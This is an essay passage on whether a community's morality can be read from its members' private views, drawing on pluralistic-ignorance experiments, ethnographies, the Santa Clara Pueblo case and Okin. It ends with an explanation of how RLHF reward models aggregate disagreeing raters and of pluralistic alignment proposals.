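Vauclair and colleagues tested this last prediction. They asked the students in their eight countries how important various values were to them and how far their society expected people to hold each one. For both ratings, they compared values of independence and change with values of tradition and order. They gave two versions of the questionnaire to different students, which let them check each result.

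Average personal ratings and average expectations correlated closely across countries, at 0.85 and 0.67 in the two versions, but across individuals the correlations were only 0.13 and -0.01. A student's own values helped to predict how wrong she thought euthanasia, abortion and the other behaviours were, but her view of what society expected did not. Her country's average did help, even after the researchers accounted for her own values. In the first version, adding her country's average personal values raised the share of variation explained from 19 to 26 per cent, while adding its average expectations instead raised it to 21 per cent.

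Schwartz's reply predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The more than 1,400 students came from only eight countries, so some other difference between those countries could have produced the result. The questionnaire also measured each student's values imprecisely. A country's average can partly correct for this, because a student's real values are probably a little closer to that average than her measured values are. Including the average could therefore improve predictions of her attitudes even if only her own values affected them.

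It is also unclear how the expectations put pressure on people. The researchers had predicted that a student's own perception of the expectations wouldn't matter, because one person's view of her society is too unreliable to represent its culture. But an expectation can hardly make someone conform if she doesn't notice it. Perhaps parents, schools and laws shape people's attitudes without anyone thinking of this as an expectation. Researchers would have to study these influences directly to find out.

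Researchers can also ask people about norms instead of personal values, which comes closer to what the norm accounts of group commitment require. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour were in 10 situations, such as singing in a library or laughing at a funeral. The paper cites earlier research finding that people in the same society generally agree about such things. So a country could have well-established norms even if its citizens' personal values varied widely.

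However, people don't always agree about their society's norms. The students in the 30-country study also answered questions about how strict their country was about its norms, and country accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in their answers. People may find it much easier to agree on a specific norm, such as not singing in a library, than on how strict their society is overall.

A better test of Schwartz's reply would follow laws, perceived norms and personal values over several decades. Finding that personal values usually changed after norms and laws would be good evidence that the normative system affects individuals. If personal values usually changed first, Schwartz's averages would look more like the source of the norms than a sign of them. Eriksson and colleagues found that everyday norms had become more permissive overall in 26 societies with data from twenty years earlier,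 though less permissive about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

Schwartz's reply defeats the argument that a community cannot have a morality of its own if its members' values vary widely. But either result would be compatible with ontological individualism, because a system outside Ruth's mind may still consist of what legislators, teachers and parents have done and what they expect of her.

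### From averages to persons

Country averages can mislead about individuals, even if they describe a culture well. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds among the individuals in those groups. In the 67-country study of morality, countries whose people rated their own social status higher tended to have smaller average moral circles. Within countries, however, Elbæk and colleagues found that people who rated their status higher had very slightly larger moral circles. Both relationships were weak. Inferring from the country averages that feeling well off narrows a person's concern for others would be an example of the fallacy.

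The correlations that Vauclair and colleagues found also show that a pattern across countries may not hold among individuals. In countries where people valued tradition highly, they also tended to think that their society expected them to. Among individuals, the two were barely related, so we can't infer that a student who valued tradition felt more pressure to do so than her classmates.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a factor that doesn't explain differences between individuals doesn't explain differences between countries either. A researcher who studied only the students' own perceptions would have missed the pattern across countries and concluded that social expectations had nothing to do with moral attitudes.

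A simpler version of the ecological fallacy is to treat a group's average as a description of each member. People in Hill are on average less accepting of assisted dying than people in Vale, and a large survey would establish this beyond reasonable doubt. But about a quarter of people in Hill are more accepting than the average person in Vale. If a doctor assumed that a patient from Hill would be more reluctant than one from Vale, she would be wrong about nearly one pair of patients in three.

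## Experiments and field studies of dissent behind a public morality

People answer international surveys in confidence, but Ruth has to work out her neighbours' views from what they say and do in front of her. Suppose the 66 members who reject the elders' teaching had never said so, and each believed that nearly everyone else accepted it. They would have good reason to keep quiet, and their silence would make the others more certain that everyone agreed. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately hold an opinion but act against it because they wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one.

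Researchers can detect pluralistic ignorance by surveying people about what they think and what they believe others think. To find out whether it affects behaviour, researchers have to correct some people's beliefs about what others think and see how those people then act.

### Saudi husbands and women's work

In 2017, fewer than 15 per cent of Saudi women aged 15 or over had a job, and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives could take one. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and met them in groups of 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their group had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three-quarters guessed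 too low.

The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Among the men who were not told, 23 per cent chose the service. The information raised this share by 9 percentage points, but only men who had underestimated the others' support were affected.

When the researchers phoned the men three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. About 6 per cent of the informed men's wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

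To check whether the men had only said what they thought educated people wanted to hear, the researchers surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. They let half of them hide their answers by showing them a list of policies and asking only how many they supported. The researchers then compared the answers for lists with and without the statement about women's work, which let them estimate support for it without knowing any individual's view. The estimate was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

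A Saudi survey company then ran a similar experiment while recruiting about 300 women for a day's work. The women could phone people from home or interview them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Only 18 per cent of the women who weren't told about men's views chose the malls, compared with about 33 per cent of those who first heard that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home.

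These experiments gave information to people chosen at random, so they are good evidence that people's beliefs about one another affected what they did. They are weaker evidence about why. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so learning the true number may have changed some men's minds about women's work as well as about their neighbours.

An experiment in Bogotá helps separate the two explanations. In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,732 couples with young children. Nearly everyone supported working mothers, but men and women underestimated other people's support, especially support among men. According to the 2026 version of the paper, correcting these beliefs did not change people's own attitudes, but it made men 9 percentage points more likely to put their wife first for a scarce career opportunity. The women's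 choices changed little.

On the simple summative account, which goes by what most members think, the young men of Riyadh approved of women working outside the home. This correctly reports their opinions but leaves out the disapproval many of them expected from one another, which evidently held some of them back. A defender could say that the men had only a social norm against women working outside the home and no moral commitment against it. This seems right, but the defender would then be conceding that we can't describe what a community upholds by listing its members' private attitudes.

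The results fit Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms much better than an account based on joint commitment, because hearing a number from a researcher would not have released the men from a joint commitment. Margaret Gilbert could answer that the men had never made one, or that some broke it once they no longer feared a rebuke. Either way, their expectations of one another explain what they did. An individualist can accept this, because a man's belief about his neighbours is a fact about him.

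### How common such mistakes are

Thinking that women should be allowed to work is a fairly weak commitment, since a man can think so and still believe that mothers should stay at home. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, confirmed that male and female Saudi students underestimated one another's overwhelming support for women working outside the home. But the students were less supportive when asked how women's work affects family life and children, and they did not overestimate this lack of support. So Saudis who expected some disapproval of working mothers may not have been entirely wrong. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes what seems to be the same survey, conducted at King Saud University in Riyadh.

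Correcting the students' mistake about the general question also had a negative effect on one of the related beliefs. Telling people that their neighbours are more liberal than they thought does not reliably make everyone more liberal.

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, looked for the same kind of mistake in 60 countries. They asked roughly half of the 66,214 people surveyed whether women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and how many out of 100 men and 100 women in their country would agree. In every country, most people supported this freedom, but respondents underestimated how many did. Averaged across countries, 91 per cent were in favour, but people guessed about 71 per cent. They underestimated men's support by 29 percentage points and women's by 13.

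These figures also show why we should be careful with the term "pluralistic ignorance". Someone who guesses 71 per cent still thinks most people are in favour, so she has no reason to believe she is in a minority. In the United States, people also guessed too low, but practically everyone in the sample supported women's freedom to work, so the guesses could hardly have been too high.

The other participants answered a question about a more controversial policy, giving women priority for leadership positions. People overestimated support for this policy in 20 countries, by as much as 20 percentage points in Poland. Bursztyn and colleagues think that most of the mistakes in the 60 countries occur because people give too much weight to minority views and exaggerate the differences between men and women.

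Research on climate change also suggests that some of these mistakes have little to do with norms. In five experiments with 5,081 people, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found that participants underestimated widespread support for climate action but overestimated how many people did rarer things, such as donating money. Ordinary errors in estimating proportions can produce both results. Correcting the errors had some effect on people's stated willingness to donate, but none on what they gave. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) similarly found that telling people the true level of public agreement was largely ineffective, at most making them slightly more willing to express their own opinion.

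Wrong guesses about other people are therefore very common, and by themselves they aren't evidence that members secretly reject a norm. The Saudi case is more convincing because correcting the guesses changed what people did. If a survey found that the 99 members underestimated how many of them reject the elders' teaching, we would still need to know whether any of them would act differently if they knew the true number.

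### Punishing people for agreeing with you

People sometimes turn on a dissenter even when they privately agree with the dissent. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, propose that people who have gone along with a group against their own judgment worry about seeming insincere, and criticise dissenters to prove their sincerity. Such criticism could sustain pluralistic ignorance, which a single dissenter ought to be able to end, as the child does in Hans Christian Andersen's story by laughing at the naked emperor.

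The researchers tested this with a wine tasting for 52 students. Each student tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, one of which had been spoiled with vinegar. Before rating them, she saw on her computer the ratings of four other tasters, whom the researchers had invented. These tasters praised one of the unspoiled samples and rated the other, on average, below the spoiled one. A fifth invented taster then disagreed with them and gave the two identical samples the same high rating. Of the 51 students with usable results, 27 had rated the second unspoiled sample below the first.

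The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Half believed their grades would be anonymous, and half believed everyone would see them. Students who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter below the other tasters when they expected their grades to be public, but above them when they expected their grades to be anonymous.

In a second experiment, students read a meaningless essay that they believed was by a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Those who rated it privately gave it an average between a C and a D, while those who rated it publicly, after seeing four other people praise it, gave it about a B minus. The students also graded one another. Those who had praised the essay graded its lone critic lower than its other admirers when their grades were public, but about the same when their grades were anonymous.

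This strategy seems to work. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed how someone who had publicly praised the essay had rated it in a confidential questionnaire. Their average guess was 7.7 out of 10 if he had also given the essay's critic a low grade, and 6.3 if he had graded everyone the same.

The results make public rebukes harder to interpret as evidence of what a community's members believe. If members of the 99-member community rebuked a man for helping with an assisted death, some of them might privately agree with him and be rebuking him to hide it, though a visitor would naturally conclude that they thought he had done wrong. Each rebuke would make other dissenters more afraid to speak, so the norm could last much longer than a simple misunderstanding would.

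We can't tell from these experiments how often this happens with moral norms. The students were strangers with little reason to expect further contact, nothing moral was at stake, and they lost nothing by criticising somebody. They also had to be somewhat unsure of their own judgment for the others to sway them. In a pilot study, the invented tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, and the 18 participants ignored them. Members of a religious community are probably more certain of their views on assisted dying than students are about wine, but they also have much more to lose if their neighbours turn against them.

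### Accepting a practice and judging it unfair

People can also go along with a practice while saying openly that it is unfair. For *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts*, Wainryb and Turiel (1994) interviewed members of the Druze community in Israel, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in which fathers and husbands have authority over their families. In one study, 88 Druze and Jewish men and teenage boys judged conflicts in which a husband or father objected to what his wife, daughter or son wanted to do, or one of them objected to what he wanted to do. In a second study, Druze women and girls were asked about such conflicts.

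Turiel's *The Culture of Morality* (2002) reports that Druze participants generally thought a wife should give way when her husband objected to something she wanted to do, but that a husband was entitled to decide for himself when his wife objected. They explained the first judgment by duties and roles, and the second by personal choice. These participants valued both duty and freedom, but they gave most of the freedom to men, so it is misleading to say that the Druze value duty and Westerners value freedom.

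The women and girls accepted that men had legitimate power over them. But they pointed out that a wife who disobeyed might lose her home or her marriage. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, reports that most of them thought the husbands' and fathers' demands were unfair.

In a later study, men, women and adolescents discussed somebody who wanted to live alone or take a job in another town. Most thought this was fine for a man but not for a woman, though they thought it would be all right for a woman if their culture allowed it. When the interviewers asked them to compare the restrictions on men and women, most of the adults and about 40 per cent of the adolescents said the difference was unfair. An 18-year-old woman said, "I believe in equality, but the culture would grant more to a male." A 14-year-old boy could see that girls would be better off with more rights but preferred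 things as they were because they were better for him.

How the interviewers asked the question affected the answers. When they asked only about a woman, people mostly mentioned tradition and gossip, and many brought up fairness only when they had to compare her with a man. The interviewers may have suggested the idea to them, but that seems unlikely to explain everything, since some of the women complained at length about their own lives. Still, interviews like these are better evidence that people can make a certain judgment than that it often occurs to them.

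Cultural psychologists, who study how cultures shape minds, have a different objection. They accept that women in traditional societies complain, but think the complaints usually concern superficial matters and don't challenge deeper commitments. Usha Menon and Richard Shweder interviewed Hindu women in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar who dragged their feet, grumbled and withheld advice when they felt unappreciated. Menon and Shweder concluded that these women were upholding a moral order in which duty and self-discipline mattered more than liberty or equality.

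Wainryb answers that such critics never explain what would count as real resistance. She points out that women elsewhere have run away from forced marriages, hidden money and formed political organisations, sometimes at the risk of being beaten or killed. This is a strong reply to the general claim that complaints are superficial. It doesn't show that Menon and Shweder misunderstood the women they met, though, since some women may endorse a practice that others in the same town would abolish.

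A woman may also accept a double standard for reasons other than believing it is right. Halabi, in *The Faith, the Honor of Women, the Land*, argues that Druze women in Israel make a "patriarchal deal", in which they give up sexual freedom in exchange for benefits such as access to higher education. If Halabi is right, they follow the rule and might even defend it in public, but they treat it more like the terms of a contract than a moral truth.

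The Druze interviews are difficult for any account that treats holding a commitment as a yes-or-no matter. A summative count would include a woman who says that a wife should obey her husband. But if she thinks so because he might throw her out, and considers his demand unfair, she hardly shares a moral commitment to obedience. Researchers who asked only whether wives should obey would count people who object to obedience as part of a consensus in favour of it.

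### How many people an ethnography rests on

Two American philosophers did fieldwork to find out how people in other cultures reasoned about morality. Richard Brandt published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954, and John Ladd published *The Structure of a Moral Code*, about the Navajo, in 1957. Ladd relied mainly on one elderly man, Bidaga, whose advice he thought gave prudent, self-interested reasons for behaving well. Brandt questioned more people, but still only a small fraction of the Hopi.

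One well-informed person can be an excellent source on some subjects. A fluent speaker can teach a linguist most of a language's grammar, and an elder could explain how the 99-member community's council makes its decisions. This knowledge is close to what Charles Taylor called intersubjective meanings, the ideas a practice needs in order to exist. But we can infer little about the other members' views on assisted dying from one elder's opinion.

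In his best-known example, Brandt reported that Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. One informant told him, "Nobody objects to this." Brandt thought that the Hopi understood birds' pain as well as he did, and that the example might therefore reveal a basic moral disagreement between them and other Americans. But the informant was guessing at other people's opinions, just as the men in Riyadh were. Some Hopi parents may have disliked the game and never mentioned it.

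In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams questioned whether anyone has the authority to say what a whole culture's morality is. Better sampling would solve part of this problem. If Brandt had asked a hundred Hopi about the birds, he would have known how many objected, but he would still have had to decide whether to call the majority's answer the Hopi view.

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod made a more radical criticism in her essay "Writing Against Culture" (1991). She argued that when anthropologists write that "the Bedouin" believe something, they make the group seem more uniform, more timeless and more different from themselves than it is. She wanted them to write about particular people, who, in a passage Wainryb quotes, "are confronted with choices, struggle with others, make conflicting statements".

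Abu-Lughod lived with Bedouin families in Egypt for nearly two years in the late 1970s and returned several times in the 1980s. *The Culture of Morality* retells some of her stories. One elderly woman had fought off three marriages her father tried to arrange. She screamed, ran away to her uncle's house and once refused food for twelve days. She eventually accepted an arranged marriage to a man she approved of. Years later, she tried to stop her son from taking another wife by warning a prospective bride that he was difficult to live with.

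A younger woman told Abu-Lughod that marrying more than one wife was "the biggest sin". She argued that the Prophet had allowed it only if a man could treat his wives fairly, and that no man could. She was criticising the practice from within her own religion, like the social critics Michael Walzer described.

These stories make it hard to believe that Bedouin women simply accepted their fathers' decisions. They don't show how many resisted, and a woman who starved herself for twelve days may have been unusual. We also need some generalisations to understand them. The elderly woman's resistance makes sense only if we know that fathers there usually arranged marriages and that daughters were supposed to accept them. Abu-Lughod herself generalised when she called polygamy oppressive to women because it causes them pain. Her criticism is convincing as a warning about hidden disagreement, but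 less convincing as a reason to stop describing shared practices.

### Two moral systems in one person

A community's disagreement can also exist within each of its members. The Urapmin, a group of about 390 people in Papua New Guinea, converted to charismatic Christianity in the late 1970s. The anthropologist Joel Robbins, who lived with them in the early 1990s, argues in *Becoming Sinners* (2004) that they adopted a complete Christian morality without giving up the one they already had.

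In the older Urapmin morality, people create and maintain relationships partly by being wilful. They make demands on others, press food on them and persuade them to live or work together, but they must balance this wilfulness with respect for what others can lawfully expect. In Urapmin Christianity, God judges each person separately, and wilfulness and anger are sins. A leader who persuades reluctant families to build a village together is therefore admirable under the older morality but has sinned under the Christian one. People who try to live up to both moralities feel guilty much of the time, and they hold frequent confessions and rituals to get rid of their sins.

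If Robbins is right, a survey could find complete agreement among the Urapmin and still miss their most important moral conflict, because everyone would be torn between the same two commitments. On the summative account, the community holds both, even though they often require opposite things. List and Pettit's theorem would not apply, since it assumes that each member's judgments are consistent before anyone combines them.

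Long fieldwork is probably the only way to discover a conflict like this, because people reveal it in confessions, quarrels and bad moods more than in answers to questions. But the findings depend heavily on the fieldworker's interpretation. The anthropologist Mark Mosko has argued that Christianity in Melanesia fits older local ideas about persons better than Robbins believes. If so, the Urapmin might have one complicated morality instead of two. We also can't tell from one group of a few hundred people how common their situation is, although many people elsewhere have tried to follow a religion that condemns ambition while working in a job that rewards it.

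### Who speaks for the Pueblo

Disputes over who represents a community's morality sometimes go to court. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the reservation and spoke the tribe's language, Tewa. But a 1939 tribal ordinance gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders and not to the children of women who did, so Martinez's children could not vote in tribal elections or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay on the reservation after her death.

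Martinez and one of her daughters sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribal governments to give people equal protection of the laws. The trial judge ruled against them because he thought overriding the tribe's decisions about membership would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed, but in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo by seven votes to one. It held that Congress had not authorised this kind of suit against a tribe in federal court.

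The Supreme Court decided who could judge whether the ordinance was fair and whether it expressed the Pueblo's values, without judging either question itself. Its ruling left Martinez to take her complaint to the tribe's own institutions. Justice Byron White objected in his dissent that Congress could hardly have meant to leave the protection of members' rights to the authorities they were complaining about.

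There is a good case for the majority's decision. The United States had taken land from Native Americans and suppressed their religions, often while claiming to improve their morals. A tribe that can't decide who belongs to it has little self-government left. Someone can accept this argument and still think the ordinance was unjust, in the same way that a person can think a foreign country has bad laws without wanting to govern it.

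The trial judge's argument about cultural identity is weaker. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon asked whose culture the rule protected, since Martinez belonged to the Pueblo as much as the men who defended the rule. The ordinance was also less than forty years old when she sued. Before it passed in 1939, the Pueblo had considered the children of mixed marriages case by case.

The judge could not have settled the matter by counting opinions, because he would first have had to decide whether to count the children whose membership was in dispute. Either choice would have assumed an answer to the question he was deciding. The same problem arises whenever people disagree about who belongs to a community, because we can't identify the majority view until we know who the members are.

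### Okin and minorities within minorities

Political theorists call people like Martinez a *minority within a minority*, a group with little power inside a community that itself has little power. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that special rights for minority cultures can make such people worse off:

1. Much of what a culture passes on concerns home life, including marriage, sex, children and inheritance.
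2. In most cultures, these arrangements give men considerable power over women.
3. So rights that help a minority to preserve its culture often help to preserve this power.
4. The people who negotiate for such rights are usually the group's leaders, most of whom are older men.
5. So a liberal state should not grant these rights without hearing from the group's women, especially its younger women.

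Okin's main example was polygamy in France, where the government quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in more than one wife during the 1980s. When reporters eventually interviewed some of the wives, the women said polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in small French flats. The policy had in effect followed the husbands' wishes, though officials believed they were respecting a culture.

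Many of Okin's critics objected to how she wrote about minority women. She had suggested that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed. She also warned that older women often help enforce rules that harm girls. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh called it "patronizing, even impertinent" to treat women who defend their culture as victims of false beliefs about their own interests. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri argued that Okin judged Islam as an outsider and overlooked Muslim women's religious arguments for equality.

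It is hard to say when someone's acceptance of an unequal practice should count. Martha Nussbaum thinks that people with very few options have chosen "only in a reduced sense". That seems right about a girl who has never been to school. But if we discount every woman who accepts a practice and listen to every woman who objects, no evidence could convince us that women support it. It would be fairer to check for things that make a woman's stated view unreliable, such as threats or ignorance of the alternatives, whether she accepts the practice or rejects it.

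Will Kymlicka largely agreed with Okin. He distinguishes rights that protect a minority from outsiders, such as control over its land, from rights to restrict its own members' freedom, and he defends only the first kind. The distinction is useful, but Santa Clara's membership rule involves both. It limited outsiders' claims on the Pueblo's land by treating female members worse than male ones. Kymlicka also thinks that showing a tribe's rule to be unjust doesn't by itself give a federal court the authority to overturn it.

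Chandran Kukathas trusts more in the right to leave. He thinks the state should mostly not interfere with a community if members who dislike its rules can leave. Okin replied in 2002 that girls often have less education than their brothers, marry earlier and have fewer ways to earn a living, so the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Leaving wouldn't have helped Martinez either, because she wanted her children to belong.

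The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar proposes dividing authority so that neither the state nor the community controls a whole area of life. For example, a religious community might decide who is married under its own rules, while the state decides how couples divide their property if they separate. Each would have a reason to treat women better, because women could turn to the other. This might work for marriage, but it would be harder to apply to the Pueblo, where membership determined who could live on the land.

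Okin's demand that governments listen to women is the easiest part of her argument to accept, but it is harder to carry out than it sounds. *The Culture of Morality* describes a village meeting in India that the anthropologist Joan Mencher attended. The women sat silently while the men discussed farming. After the men left, 15 or 20 women surrounded Mencher and her colleagues with a long list of grievances against the men. A record of the meeting alone would have missed these grievances.

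## How AI training methods decide whose values count

Suppose the hospital near the 99-member community puts a chatbot on its website, and Ruth asks it whether it would be wrong to help her friend arrange an assisted death. The answer will depend partly on people she has never met, because developers train chatbots on human judgments about which answers are better. The developers have to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them. They can take sides in a moral dispute without noticing, as the French officials did when they followed the husbands' wishes and believed they were respecting a culture.

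### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, after which it can imitate a patient teacher or an internet bully. To turn it into an assistant, they usually train it on good sample answers and then on people's comparisons between answers. Training on comparisons most often takes the form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

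1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, usually a paid rater, chooses the better one.
3. From many such choices, the developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to give any answer a score. They adjust it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
4. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

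The reward model replaces the raters in the last step, which involves far more answers than people could read. Developers usually treat its scores as predictions. If answers A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), the predicted chance that a rater will prefer A is:

e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance.

Some developers use *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model makes the comparisons by applying a short list of written principles.

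The formula refers to answers but not to the people who judge them. If Ruth rejects an answer that her neighbour likes, the reward model has to fit both choices with the same scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data. A rater's identity, income and religion are usually hidden context.

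### How pooling settles a disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to Ruth's question. Answer A tells her the decision is hers, B explains the arguments on both sides, and C tells her helping would be wrong. Sixty raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

Most raters put A first, and A would beat either of the other answers by 60 votes to 40. But A loses under the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each rater gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last:

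| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when differences between people are hidden, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, which ranks them by how often each one wins, averaged over all its rivals. For example, with three possible answers, A might win 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C, an average of 60 per cent. If B wins every comparison with C, it averages 70 per cent, despite winning only 40 per cent against A. C averages 20 per cent. B therefore ranks first, even though A wins most comparisons between the two.

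If raters compare every pair equally often, the scores that best fit their choices are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose B over A, when only 40 per cent would. No set of scores could fit all the choices, because matching A's 60–40 win over each rival would require equal scores for B and C, and every rater prefers B to C.

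B may well be the fairer answer, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But the developers may not have realised that they were using this rule, and it has some odd effects. Without C as an option, A would have won by 60 to 40. The 60 people who prefer A could also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would change the totals to 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

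Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Including the information benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but four out of five users prefer the answer without it.

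No training method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from people's comparisons alone. Training on pooled comparisons does rank answers by average benefit if individual benefits vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That seems unlikely for moral questions, since people may care little about one answer and passionately about another.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores. Real training approximates these conditions, so it probably only approximates a Borda count.

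Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data that combined some raters' judgments of helpfulness with others' judgments of harmlessness, without labels to distinguish them. Differences between the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in estimated scores for the combined data, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness judgments alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness judgments alone. Developers can use a low figure to detect a hidden disagreement even if they never recorded its source, though they still have to decide what to do about it.

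More recently, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model which maximises average preference may be "well-aligned to no one in particular". They cite research that found ChatGPT's cultural profile to be a hybrid matching no real population. Their warning resembles the objection that averaging a divided community's priorities can produce an outlook that none of its members has.

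### Population, group, person or principles

Pooled training treats the raters as a single population. In Christian List's terms, the resulting scores express an aggregate attitude.

Raters sometimes have even less influence than this description suggests. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company can give raters precise instructions about what to prefer. The raters then resemble jurors more than voters, because they apply the company's rules whatever they think of them.

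Other methods look elsewhere for the values that a model should follow, with different results for a community whose members disagree:

| What the developers do | Whose values set the standard | What can happen to a divided community |
|---|---|---|
| Pool raters' own preferences | The raters, as one population | Its members barely count unless many of them are raters |
| Give raters a rubric | The company | Its members count only if the company considers them |
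| Steer the model towards a group | The group, as somebody has described it | The official or average view can hide the dissenters |
| Personalise the model | Each user | Each member gets answers that suit her |
| Train the model on agreed principles | The people who agreed them | Its members' common ground survives, but contested commitments may not |

The group can also be an organisation. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) proposes models that faithfully adopt a particular institution's policy, and argues that pooled training may encode a consensus instead. In one of the areas it studied, models had similarly accurate outputs even though some matched the organisation's decision process much more closely than others. If this is common, a hospital couldn't tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether the chatbot was following the hospital's policy or another one that usually gives the same result.

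In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we shouldn't call a system aligned without specifying for whom, and what others lose as a result. Developers, companies, users and the people a system affects can have different interests. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing these conflicts, partly by settling how affected communities can challenge a decision. On this view, a better method of combining judgments would not by itself give the 99 members a say in the hospital's chatbot.

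### Three kinds of pluralism

By 2024, many researchers wanted models to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away, but they meant different things by this. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three aims:

- *Overton pluralism.* The model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Asked about assisted dying, it would explain the positions of all three factions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
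- *Steerable pluralism.* The model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies. Asked to answer as the elders would, it would condemn assisted dying.
- *Distributional pluralism.* The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Asked 300 times for the view of one of the 99 members, it would give each faction's view about 100 times.

The aims suit different purposes. A distributionally pluralistic model could help a researcher simulate a survey, but if Ruth asked it for advice, she would get one of three answers by chance. An Overton-pluralistic model would serve her better. However, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many can make a fringe view look respectable. Steering can stereotype a group's members if it relies on a broad description of the group.

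Sorensen and colleagues also suggested that preference training could make models less representative. Training on ordinary text teaches a model to give answers about as often as people write them, whereas preference training rewards the highest-scoring answers. They compared models' answers with national survey responses, using a distance measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before preference training to 0.53 after it, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The models tested are now old and came from only a few families, but the pattern was nearly the same in every family.

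One proposal is to make the choice of rule explicit by modeling each person's ratings separately and then combining them with a formula chosen in advance. Suppose 66 of a group's 99 members rate an answer 9 out of 10 and the rest rate it 1, while everyone rates a second answer 5. The first answer wins if the formula takes the average (6.3 against 5), and the second wins if the formula counts only the lowest rating (1 against 5). Developers would still have to decide which formula is fair, but the members could at least see the formula and object to it.

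Since then, researchers have tried to build these aims into training. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several community-specific ones and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives directly. In *LIVS* (2025), researchers used a process centred on local communities to collect preferences about images of public spaces, judged by several criteria. About half of the comparisons were neutral, which suggests that asking the right community doesn't always produce a preference to train on.

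The three aims leave open whose judgments define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) raise this question in their October survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second choose option A. A model that reversed these figures would be badly wrong about both groups but exactly right about the population, half of whom choose A.

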